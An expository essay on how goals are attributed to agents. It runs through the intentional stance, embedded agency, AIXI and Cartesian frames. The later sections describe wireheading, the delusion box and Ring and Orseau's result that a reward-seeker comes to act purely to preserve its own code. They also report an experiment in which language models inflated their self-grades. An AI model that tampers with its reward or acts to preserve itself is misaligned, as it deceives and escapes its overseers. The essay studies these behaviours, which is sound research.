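# How an agent's goals are represented in a model of the world

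## What it means to say that a system has a goal

To say that a system has a goal is to say that it steers events towards some outcomes and away from others. People say this about each other, animals, companies and, increasingly, AI systems, which now write software and carry out long projects with little supervision. Philosophers have argued for decades about what would make such a claim true. AI safety researchers have joined the argument because they want to know what a machine is steering towards before anyone relies on it.

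An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as much as its goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even a drone with a friendly goal is unsafe if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. An observer sees only the flight and has to guess both the goal and the map. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for doing this reliably.

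A goal attribution is the claim that a system pursues a particular goal. Stating this claim precisely requires a model, which is a simplified description whose parts represent parts of the world. The model must include the system, its surroundings and the relevant outcomes.

### The mouse and the cheese

The standard toy example is a mouse. In the version in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. One of the end squares, usually the one on the right, contains cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slides the opposite way from the one it chose.

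The mouse is the agent, which means it picks between options. The squares, the ice and the cheese make up its environment. A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it has observed into actions. "Go towards the smell of cheese" is a policy, and so is "always go right", which ignores the smell. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here it gives 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. Doubling both numbers, or adding ten to each, would describe the same preferences. Since the ice makes the outcome of every choice uncertain, the usual assumption is that an agent with this utility function picks the policy with the highest average utility.

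Real animals rarely see their whole environment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the mouse as an example in measuring how well a claimed goal predicts behaviour. In one variant, the mouse knows neither its own position nor the cheese's, and can only smell which direction the cheese is in. It smells, picks a direction, moves, and repeats. Problems of this kind are called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly. At each step it receives an observation, which carries partial information about the state, and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. Rewards are numbers that score what happens along the way.

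A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each depends on others, and it predicts the effect of changing any of them. A model of the mouse on the ice needs only three variables: which way the mouse chooses to go, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice influences the mouse's position, which influences whether it gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside, or changes the rule that governs it, to see what follows. Lifting the mouse into the left square sets its position, while permanently moving the cheese changes the rule that connects position to getting the cheese. Levine uses a smoke machine to explain how intervening differs from observing. Seeing smoke makes it more likely that there is a fire, but making smoke with a machine need not.

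### Why the surroundings belong in the claim

A goal concerns outcomes, and an action's outcome depends on the agent's surroundings. Even a complete record of the agent's movements is therefore not enough to determine its goal. For example, if a film shows only the mouse's body, a viewer who sees the mouse step to the right cannot tell whether it moved towards the cheese or away from it, because the film does not show where the cheese is.

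Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random does as well as the most careful search, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether a mouse is looking for cheese or just walking about. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues prove that, on their measure, a system never scores as goal-directed towards something it cannot affect.

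The same holds for machines. Levine considers a thermostat rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. It still sends the same signal when the temperature drops, but that signal now makes the room colder. Inspecting the thermostat alone would not reveal whether it warms rooms or cools them. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, makes a similar point about written directions to a house. A list of left and right turns leads to a particular address without containing it. Given two such lists, a reader could not tell whether they lead to the same place without walking the routes or tracing them on a detailed map. Similarly, a reader could not tell what outcome a policy leads to, or whether two policies lead to the same one, without knowing the environment.

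MacDermott and colleagues use causal models because they take pursuing a goal to mean having a particular causal effect on the environment, a view they describe as common among philosophers but not universal. A table of which movements tend to go with which outcomes would not be enough, since the claim that a mouse goes right *in order to* get the cheese implies something about what it would do if going right no longer led to the cheese.

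A system can also have an effect without having a goal. In an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues discuss a Mr Jones who waters his lawn. He has options, because he can leave the sprinkler off, and influence, because watering makes the grass greener. His watering is purposeful because he probably would not bother if the grass did not need water. Kenton and colleagues use this last condition to define an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

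Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it does not adapt when someone swaps the heater for a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They conclude that the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. This conclusion seems less certain for a trained system that can read about a change in its surroundings and respond immediately, as a language model can.

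Whether a system counts as having a goal also depends on which variables the model includes. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around his garden. Anyone who attributes a goal to a system has already decided which parts of the world to include in the model.

### Two things called a model

So far "model" has meant the observer's model, which is built by whoever describes the system and includes the agent as one part. The three squares with a mouse in the middle are an example. But the mouse may also have a model of its own. An agent's world model is whatever inside the agent predicts how its surroundings will develop and respond to its actions. In Levine's notation, this model has two components, one for which states of the world produce which observations and one for how actions change the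 state. The real world may not match either component.

Anyone who describes the mouse has a model, but the mouse may not have a world model of its own, since a creature can simply turn towards the stronger smell without predicting anything. The essay *Goal-directedness* distinguishes the two as "base model" and "explainer model", and notes that a goal can be defined on either one.

Suppose the cheese has been on the right every day for a month. Overnight somebody moves it to the left, and the mouse, which has a cold and smells nothing, goes right as usual. Take first the goal as written in the observer's model: end up in the square that contains the cheese. A capable mouse with this goal should have gone left, so an observer who attends to nothing else must conclude that the mouse has lost interest in cheese, or has started to avoid it. Now write the goal in the agent's world model: end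 up in the square where, as far as the mouse can tell, the cheese is. This version predicts the step to the right. For a month the two gave identical predictions, and they came apart on the first morning the mouse was wrong. (A bare habit of going right would fit as well. To rule it out, one would let the mouse see the cheese on the left and watch whether it changes its ways.)

The essay describes a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. If the only test of a goal is how well it predicts the wasp's behaviour, "it wants to be in the trap" is a better answer than "it wants sugar". The essay's other examples are a weak chess player who keeps losing to a stronger one, and so looks like someone trying to lose, and an animal that avoids both poisonous and sweet berries because it cannot tell them apart. If eating a poisonous berry scores −100 and eating a sweet one scores +2, avoiding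 both is sensible when more than about one plant in fifty is poisonous, though it looks wasteful to an observer who can see the difference.

The essay's remedy is to start with the goal in the observer's model, describe how the agent's model differs from the observer's, and then translate the goal into the agent's model. The more complicated the difference, the more it counts against the explanation. Without such a penalty, an observer could defend attributing any goal to the agent by inventing a suitable false belief.

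Sometimes the two models differ in their concepts. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this to show that a goal need not be completely encoded inside the agent, because the environment helps to define it. One could also say that the mouse was always searching for yellow things, and that cheese was the only yellow thing around. Adding a lump of yellow wax would reveal the difference between these descriptions, but not which one was right before the wax was there. A similar choice is whether the goal has to refer to the mouse itself, so that it is about *this* mouse eating rather than any mouse eating.

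Allowing for beliefs makes it harder to infer a goal from behaviour. A mouse that steps right may want cheese and think it is on the right, or loathe cheese and think it is on the left. More generally, Levine states that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour alone, even in principle, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour.

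### Good predictions or a state inside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known proposal about which further assumptions are reasonable. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will behave as it was designed to, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and works out the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. One then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

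The working rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as that the cheese was moved overnight. For ordinary mice in ordinary circumstances, the rule easily excludes the interpretation that the mouse loathes cheese, because the mouse has smelled the cheese on the right and so believes it is there, and mice need food.

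Dennett then makes the much stronger claim that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably. He considers the objection that everything would then qualify, even the lectern in his lecture room. One could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answers that this description adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to match. The same problem arises in the mathematics. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that if a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every policy is equally good. Anything then counts as an agent, but attributing that utility function to it does not help predict what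 it will do.

Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective matter. He argues that Martians who could compute the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss something real if they failed to notice that countless different finger movements would have placed the same order. Rajcic and Søgaard start from much the same ideas but conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Dennett grants that rival interpretations may fit one person about equally well, and Rajcic and Søgaard do not deny that some models fit better than others. They disagree about whether a fact about fit is a fact about the system.

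The contrasting view is that a goal must correspond to a distinct internal state that helps produce the behaviour. One of Dennett's own stories shows the appeal of this view. A programmer said of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was a good guide to beating the program, yet nothing in the program stated that aim. Cummins describes ways this could happen. The part that scores moves might favour aggressive play, which suits the middle of a game, and so bring the queen out too soon. Or good opponents might keep drawing the queen out, in which case the goal is really theirs. Cummins argues that even a program with an explicit instruction to move the queen early would only execute that rule, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when pulled. A belief requires a representation that exists in the running system, that the system can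 use as a premise in reasoning and that evidence can overturn. By an analogous standard for goals, a mouse that merely turns towards smells has no goal, but a mouse that keeps the same target and works out a detour when the way is blocked might have one.

The internal account is appealing for AI safety. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour is not enough to identify a system's goal, because a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with a harmful goal may behave well for as long as that serves the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, or even one system at different times, can pursue the same goal through quite different internal workings, so there may be no common internal state to look for.

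Some critics would dismiss both accounts. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that an AI system is just a mechanism, and that talk of its goals is only a useful heuristic. But a mouse is a mechanism too, so being a mechanism cannot rule out having goals. The paper also argues that a system trained only to minimise its errors could still develop, as a by-product, internal states that play the role of beliefs.

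Dennett regards it as beyond serious doubt that there is a real pattern in behaviour, which the intentional stance picks up. He treats it as a separate hypothesis that a second pattern of roughly the same shape inside the brain produces the first. He expects some version of this hypothesis to prove correct, mainly because nobody has thought of another way for a finite brain to cope with so many possible situations, but he insists that it might be false. Even if the inner pattern were found, what its states are about would still depend partly on the system's surroundings. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and its states concern a particular boiler only because somebody attached it to that boiler. More complex systems fit fewer environments, which narrows down what their states could be about but never quite settles it.

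A goal could be an object in the model or a description of the model as a whole. If it is an object, someone could in principle find it and change it while leaving the rest alone, so that the mouse still knew where the cheese was but ran the other way. If it is a description of the whole, there is no such part to change. "Seeks cheese" then summarizes how the mouse's habits, the ice and the position of the cheese fit together, just as "gets its queen out early" summarized how a chess program and its opponents interacted. Writing a utility function into the observer's model doesn't settle which view is right, because an observer can write one even for an inanimate object such as a lectern. Researchers also disagree about how to represent utility. Kenton and colleagues draw the mouse's utility as a variable in the causal model, while Jørgensen and colleagues treat utility as a way of scoring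 the variables rather than as one of them.

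## Placing the agent inside the model

An observer describing the mouse in its maze has to model both and decide how to connect them. The standard theory of rational choice connects them through only two channels, one for actions and one for observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with a man called Alexei playing a video game, who interacts with the game only through the screen and the controller.

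The game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. Alexei can work out what each sequence of presses would produce, score the results and choose the best. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he can consider every possible game and rule out those that the screen contradicts. He never has to think about himself, since nothing in the game can reach his brain. His goal is the score, which could be swapped for a different one without changing the game or his knowledge of it. If every agent were like Alexei, a goal would clearly be an object in the model.

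Real agents are more like Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's other character. She is an embedded agent, meaning a physical part of the world she models and tries to improve. An observer outside that world can draw Emmy fairly easily, by leaving an Emmy-shaped hole in the drawing of the world. Emmy can't step outside the world, so her model of it has to include her. Anyone who states her goal in terms of that model faces the same difficulty.

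### What happens to the goal

Demski and Garrabrant describe four interrelated complications. One is that Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. Suppose the world contains a second robot with the same source code and memories, and the two play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each robot 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If Emmy's action is only what her own body does, defecting earns her more whatever the other robot does. If her action also includes what her copy does, because identical programs decide alike, cooperating earns her 3 points and defecting earns her 1. In both cases her goal is to get as many points for herself as possible, but "she picks the action that best serves her goal" has no definite meaning until we specify which events count as her action. An observer who counts only what her own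 body does may mistake her self-interested cooperation for generosity.

Emmy is also much smaller than her world. Alexei's utility function can score complete histories of a game. Emmy cannot hold even one complete history of her world in her head, so she has to think, and define her goal, in coarse terms such as tables and chairs. If she later learns a better model in which those things do not appear, it is unclear what her goal refers to. Coarseness has an advantage, though. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people can keep their values through a revolution in physics because they never defined those values in terms of atoms and quarks.

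An agent that reasons about itself can go wrong even in a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose a program can read its own source code and its only goal is money. It searches for a proof that "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Now suppose there were a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The program would find the proof and take the five, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), whenever one can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time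 to search, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

An observer judging by behaviour would conclude that this program prefers less money. Yet its code compares amounts of money and picks the option with the larger proved payoff, as its stated goal would suggest. The error is in its beliefs about the action it doesn't take. Using probabilities doesn't fix this by itself, because an agent that is certain of taking the five has to divide zero by zero to calculate the payoff it would expect from taking the ten.

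One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what its other options lead to. Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which an interviewer can read the source code of an applicant for a security guard job. A single random theft might go unpunished, since it is weak evidence of the applicant's character, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not be hired. Random trials would therefore mislead the applicant about the consequences of a policy of stealing.

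The last complication is that the world can change the parts Emmy is made of, including those that hold the goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists spying, manipulation and damage among the things an environment can do to an agent, and notes that a damaged agent is less able to maximise its utility function. If programmers reward a machine by pressing a button, "it seeks reward" and "it seeks what the programmers reward" make the same predictions as long as the button is out of reach. Once the machine can reach the button, it has reason to seize it under the first goal but not the second. Demski and Garrabrant describe a design, due to Daniel Dewey, in which the machine uses its present scoring rule to evaluate the expected outcome of each plan. It therefore judges a plan to tamper with the rule by the untampered rule, and generally rejects it. A statement of Emmy's goal is incomplete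 unless it distinguishes seeking reward from seeking what the programmers reward, though the distinction would make no difference for Alexei.

### Why AIXI cannot find itself in the world

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised in 2000, is Alexei turned into mathematics. At step *k* it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

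The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum is over the programs that would output a given series of observations *o* and rewards *r* in response to the agent's actions *a*. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step *m*, when the agent's life ends. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may send and select the best action at every later step.

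The goal is the term in square brackets, which is as separate from everything else as Alexei's score. Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. He called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a definition than an algorithm.

AIXI is not among the programs *q*. To choose an action, it must add up contributions from all of them, including those that run forever without producing anything, and no program can finish that sum. A world that contains AIXI must produce AIXI's behaviour, so no program *q* describes that world correctly either. AIXI therefore gives such a world a probability of zero, which Bayesian updating cannot raise because it works by multiplication. Game theorists would say that AIXI's beliefs lack a "grain of truth".

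Lengthening the list by giving the programs an oracle still leaves the agent off it. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, such as whether another program ever halts. An agent that plans over these stronger programs has to be stronger still, so it is missing from the new list for the same reason. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem between two players who model each other. Adding the first player's best strategy to the second player's list of possibilities changes the second player's best strategy, which may then be missing from the first player's list, and so on.

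Nobody can run AIXI, but *The Problem with AIXI* argues that its separation of agent from world would still be a problem in a computable approximation. The approximation would be a physical object, so its surroundings could affect it in invisible and sometimes drastic ways.

Some of the alleged failures of AIXI are less convincing than they look. In a game that Nate Soares proposed, a box destroys the prizes inside it if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's computation. Soares argued that AIXI could not cope because it has no concept of its thinking running on hardware that heats up. Wyeth (2025) replies in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn from experience that the prizes are destroyed after some of them. Wyeth gives a better example of failure, suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans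 up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI predicts its observations but *plans* its actions, so it would never learn to expect the misbehaviour and would keep returning to those rooms with a plan to behave properly.

### Putting the agent's actions into the prediction

The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as more data. The agent predicts the whole interleaved sequence of actions, observations and rewards, rather than just predicting observations and rewards from actions, and keeps the same preference for short programs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this agent joint AIXI. People had generally assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

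Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this rule. The probability it gives to the true record of rewards falls towards zero, whereas the probability given by AIXI's original predictor always stays above some fixed positive number. One possible reason is that in joint AIXI a hypothesis gains weight for predicting the actions as well as the rewards, so a hypothesis that is wrong about the environment can still gain weight by predicting the agent's actions correctly.

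The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence of actions by itself, so they have shown that the usual guarantee of learning fails, but not that the agent would misbehave. The original predictor's probabilities can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if these probabilities are rescaled at every step to add up to one, the predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open question.

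*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a different agent, Self-AIXI, which keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment and another, its self-model, about its own policy. At each step it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward if it afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts, rather than planning its whole future. The self-model then learns from that action. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI if its real policy is among the policies it considers and its behaviour is "sensible" in situations that its own choices do not lead to.

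Wyeth thinks the second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and illustrates the problem with an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to cross to another island and is an excellent swimmer. But it has never been in the water, and its self-model allows some chance that it would choose to sink once there. So it stays on the beach and never learns what it would do. An observer would probably conclude that its goal is to stay where it is. An agent that planned its whole route, as AIXI does, would jump in and swim, but it would also walk back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that allows for losing control of its future actions must be able to distrust itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) drops the disputed assumptions by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, and proves that its choices then become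 nearly optimal in the long run. Random actions would get the swimmer into the water, but they could also kill it in a world with real traps.

The first condition, that the agent's policy be on its own list, was the older problem. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to mapping a road that is still being built by people who will see the map and build the road to contradict it, so no definite map can be right. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution in 2015 using reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Asked whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*, a reflective oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random. A program might ask whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer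 is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

With such an oracle, an agent can belong to the class of things it reasons about. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of policies that contains the Self-AIXI policy defined over that same class. Catt and colleagues had assumed that such a class exists but gave no example. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can approach their answers through endless revision, although it cannot determine how close it is. Every agent in the world has to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate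 players but reasonable for one agent predicting itself. The agents also still have unlimited computing power, so the construction does not address the problem of Emmy being smaller than her world.

Meulemans and colleagues go furthest in putting the agent into its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and everything it observes. A weighted mixture of universes gives a self-model, which predicts the agent's next action from the history, and an environment model, which predicts its next observation from the history and that action. To choose, the agent keeps the environment model and tries different policies in place of the self-model, looking for the one that brings the most reward. Its own choice still counts as evidence about which universe it is in. When two copies play the prisoner's dilemma, each can therefore treat its own cooperation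 as a sign that the other will cooperate, and both do well without any altruism in their goals.

For this to work, the mixture must give every action some probability after every history, so that the agent never has to divide by zero. Meulemans and colleagues note that a broad enough set of universes guarantees that every action has some probability. The agent's expectations can still be unreasonable, though. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If that expectation is why it always goes left, it is making the same mistake as in the five-and-ten problem, but with probabilities instead of proofs.

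Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the universes add. Meulemans and colleagues say that Self-AIXI is still detached from its environment because it models itself and the world separately. Wyeth calculates that once both models use a reflective oracle, the weights that the separate and joint versions give to hypotheses differ only by a constant factor, so either kind of agent could learn what the other assumes. If Wyeth is right, an agent can find out, at least in part, that it is embedded in its environment.

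In all these variants, the agent now predicts its own actions, but as in Hutter's original model, it still maximises a sum of numbers received through an observation channel. Someone also still decides beforehand which symbols in the record are actions and which are observations. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped even this distinction. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a string of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn anything useful about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

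### Where the agent ends

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices such as where to draw the line around it. Biologists and philosophers commonly set four conditions for agency, and the paper argues that checking each one requires a prior commitment. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, but the physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. An agent must be the source of its own actions, but whether it is depends on the variables in the causal model. It must have a goal, but it is as easy to credit a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees with a goal as it is to credit Dennett's lectern with one, so we need a rule for which goals count. And it must adapt, but a fixed rule that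 gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive by one standard and rigid by another. Abel and colleagues call a set of these four commitments a reference frame, and they consider the choice of each commitment arbitrary.

The boundary alone can change which goal an observer attributes. Take a thermostat and heater, and a resident who sometimes turns the dial. Draw the line around the thermostat and the heater, and the goal is to hold the room at whatever temperature the dial shows. Draw it so that it takes in the resident as well, and the goal is to keep the resident comfortable. One muggy evening the resident turns the dial from 21 down to 18. On the first description the agent has just acquired a new goal. On the second it has the same goal as before and has taken a step towards it. Nothing in the house settles which is right. (Whether a trained network's training process belongs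 inside the line is a question of the same kind.)

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes looking at how a system processes information, and reserving agency for the highest of three classes of processing. That may well help to tell thermostats from animals, but we have to decide where a system stops before we can examine how it processes information, so this account also needs a way to set the boundary.

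A better reply is that frames matter but are not all equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. In the house, the wider boundary lets one predict when the dial will move, which the narrower one does not. The narrower one lets one predict the heater's next ten minutes from two numbers, without knowing anything about the resident. A boundary around the dial and the neighbour's cat does not help one predict anything useful. The choice of boundary therefore depends on what one wants to predict, but given that, some boundaries do in fact work better than others, so "arbitrary" seems too strong a word. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but it is not a matter of opinion. However, physics has exact rules for translating a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues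 offer a philosophical argument and say that a precise definition of frames and a formal proof are still to come.

Several formalisms at least make the dividing line explicit. One can cut a graph of variables in two, or look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the statistical dependence between an inside and an outside. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames take a set of possible worlds and arrange them in a table, with a row for each thing the agent might do and a column for each thing the environment might do. Here is one for a heater in a room with a window:

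| | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| **Heater on** | warm | cold |
| **Heater off** | cold | cold |

If the agent controls only the heater, no row is warm in every column, so the agent can guarantee a cold room but not a warm one. Moving the window inside the agent's boundary rearranges the same four cells into four rows and one column. The agent can now guarantee a warm room by switching on the heater and shutting the window. Both tables describe the house correctly, but if the room stays cold because the window is open, that is the agent's choice only in the second table, so only the second gives a reason to doubt that the agent wants the room warm.

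## Choosing what the goal is about

Once an observer has drawn a boundary around an agent, each variable in the model lies outside the boundary, inside it or across it. A goal can be about any of these variables. AIXI's goal is about rewards, which cross the boundary from outside. A designer could base the goal on other variables, and this choice changes what the agent does.

In a Cartesian world model, a goal can be about four kinds of thing: states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states and actions. The model is a POMDP with the reward removed and the internal states added, and it is named after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. Four maps connect its parts. *Execute* turns the environment's current state and the agent's action into a new state. *Observe* turns that new state and the action into an observation. *Orient* turns the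 observation and the agent's old internal state into a new internal state. *Decide*, which the agent itself supplies, turns its internal state into its next action.

Nothing in this model scores outcomes, so whoever uses it has to add a utility function and choose its inputs. Suppose a company wants a machine that makes paperclips. It could build any of these:

| The utility function is about | Example agent | A shortcut to high utility |
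|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | Scores the number of paperclips that exist | None |
| Observations | Scores the number of paperclips its camera shows | Hold a photograph of paperclips up to the lens |
| Internal states | Scores the number of paperclips in its memory | Edit the memory |
| Actions | Scores each wire-bending movement it makes | Make the movement without any wire |
| Hidden variables of its own world model | Scores the number of paperclips its model infers from what it has seen and done | None that its model recognises, but the model may be wrong |

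The machine in the top row is an ideal. *Decide* works only from internal states, so any machine can respond only to an estimate of the number of paperclips, not to the actual number. According to the reference page *Values*, an agent's values must ultimately be specified in terms of its world model. The machine in the bottom row is as close to the ideal as anyone could get. Like the machine that scores its memory, it relies on something inside itself, but it judges a plan by how many paperclips its present world model predicts the plan would produce. The model predicts that editing the memory would produce none.

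Real goals often mix these kinds. Someone who wants good outcomes but won't lie to get them cares about both the environment and their own actions. Anyone who dislikes pain also cares about an internal state.

Behaviour alone rarely reveals which kind of goal an agent has. If Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, the natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she could also care only about her observations and hate the sight of the headset going on. The second explanation needs a special clause for every such case, which is a reason to prefer the first, simpler one. Simplicity doesn't help with a thermostat, because each temperature reading produces exactly one internal state, and a goal about readings is as simple as a goal about internal states.

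### The delusion box

Observations are a convenient choice because the designer knows their format in advance, and the format stays the same however much the agent learns. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau showed how this choice can go wrong by adding a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. One part of each action affects the environment, and the other is a program for the box to run. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

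Take an agent like AIXI, whose utility is the reward in its latest observation, with a maximum of 1. Say it gives probability *p* to the existence of the box and expects an average reward of *r̄* if it works honestly in a world with a box. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least *p* per step. Working honestly is worth at most *pr̄* + (1 − *p*), even if every world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

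$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is about 67%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. The agent can experiment with the box until it is as sure as it needs to be, so a higher reward for honest work only delays the outcome.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box as well. One has a goal that certain observations satisfy, and it programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that meets it. The other is rewarded for predicting its next observation, and it makes the box show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a display it programmed itself.

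The reward-seeking agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it doesn't have to blind itself. This matters if the environment can damage its code, because losing the code that keeps the box running is the only danger it still faces. Under some simplifying assumptions, Ring and Orseau show that the best possible reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

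Researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves instead of looking for food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof that manipulating the reward can beat acting honestly in POMDPs where the reward depends only on the observation. Suppose a manipulative action always produces an observed reward of 1, the maximum, while honest actions earn at most *r* < 1 on average. If future rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step, always manipulating is worth 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can earn. One honest action followed by the best possible future is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is therefore better by at least 1 − *r*, whatever the value of γ.

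Africa and Ting then trained two small language models to grade their own answers, and used the grade as the reward. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Part of the gap was ordinary overconfidence, since models whose grades had no effect on their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. The other model, Mistral-7B, also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right, so a model can wirehead and still do the task. A habit of giving high grades would have earned the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether either model had a goal about grades.

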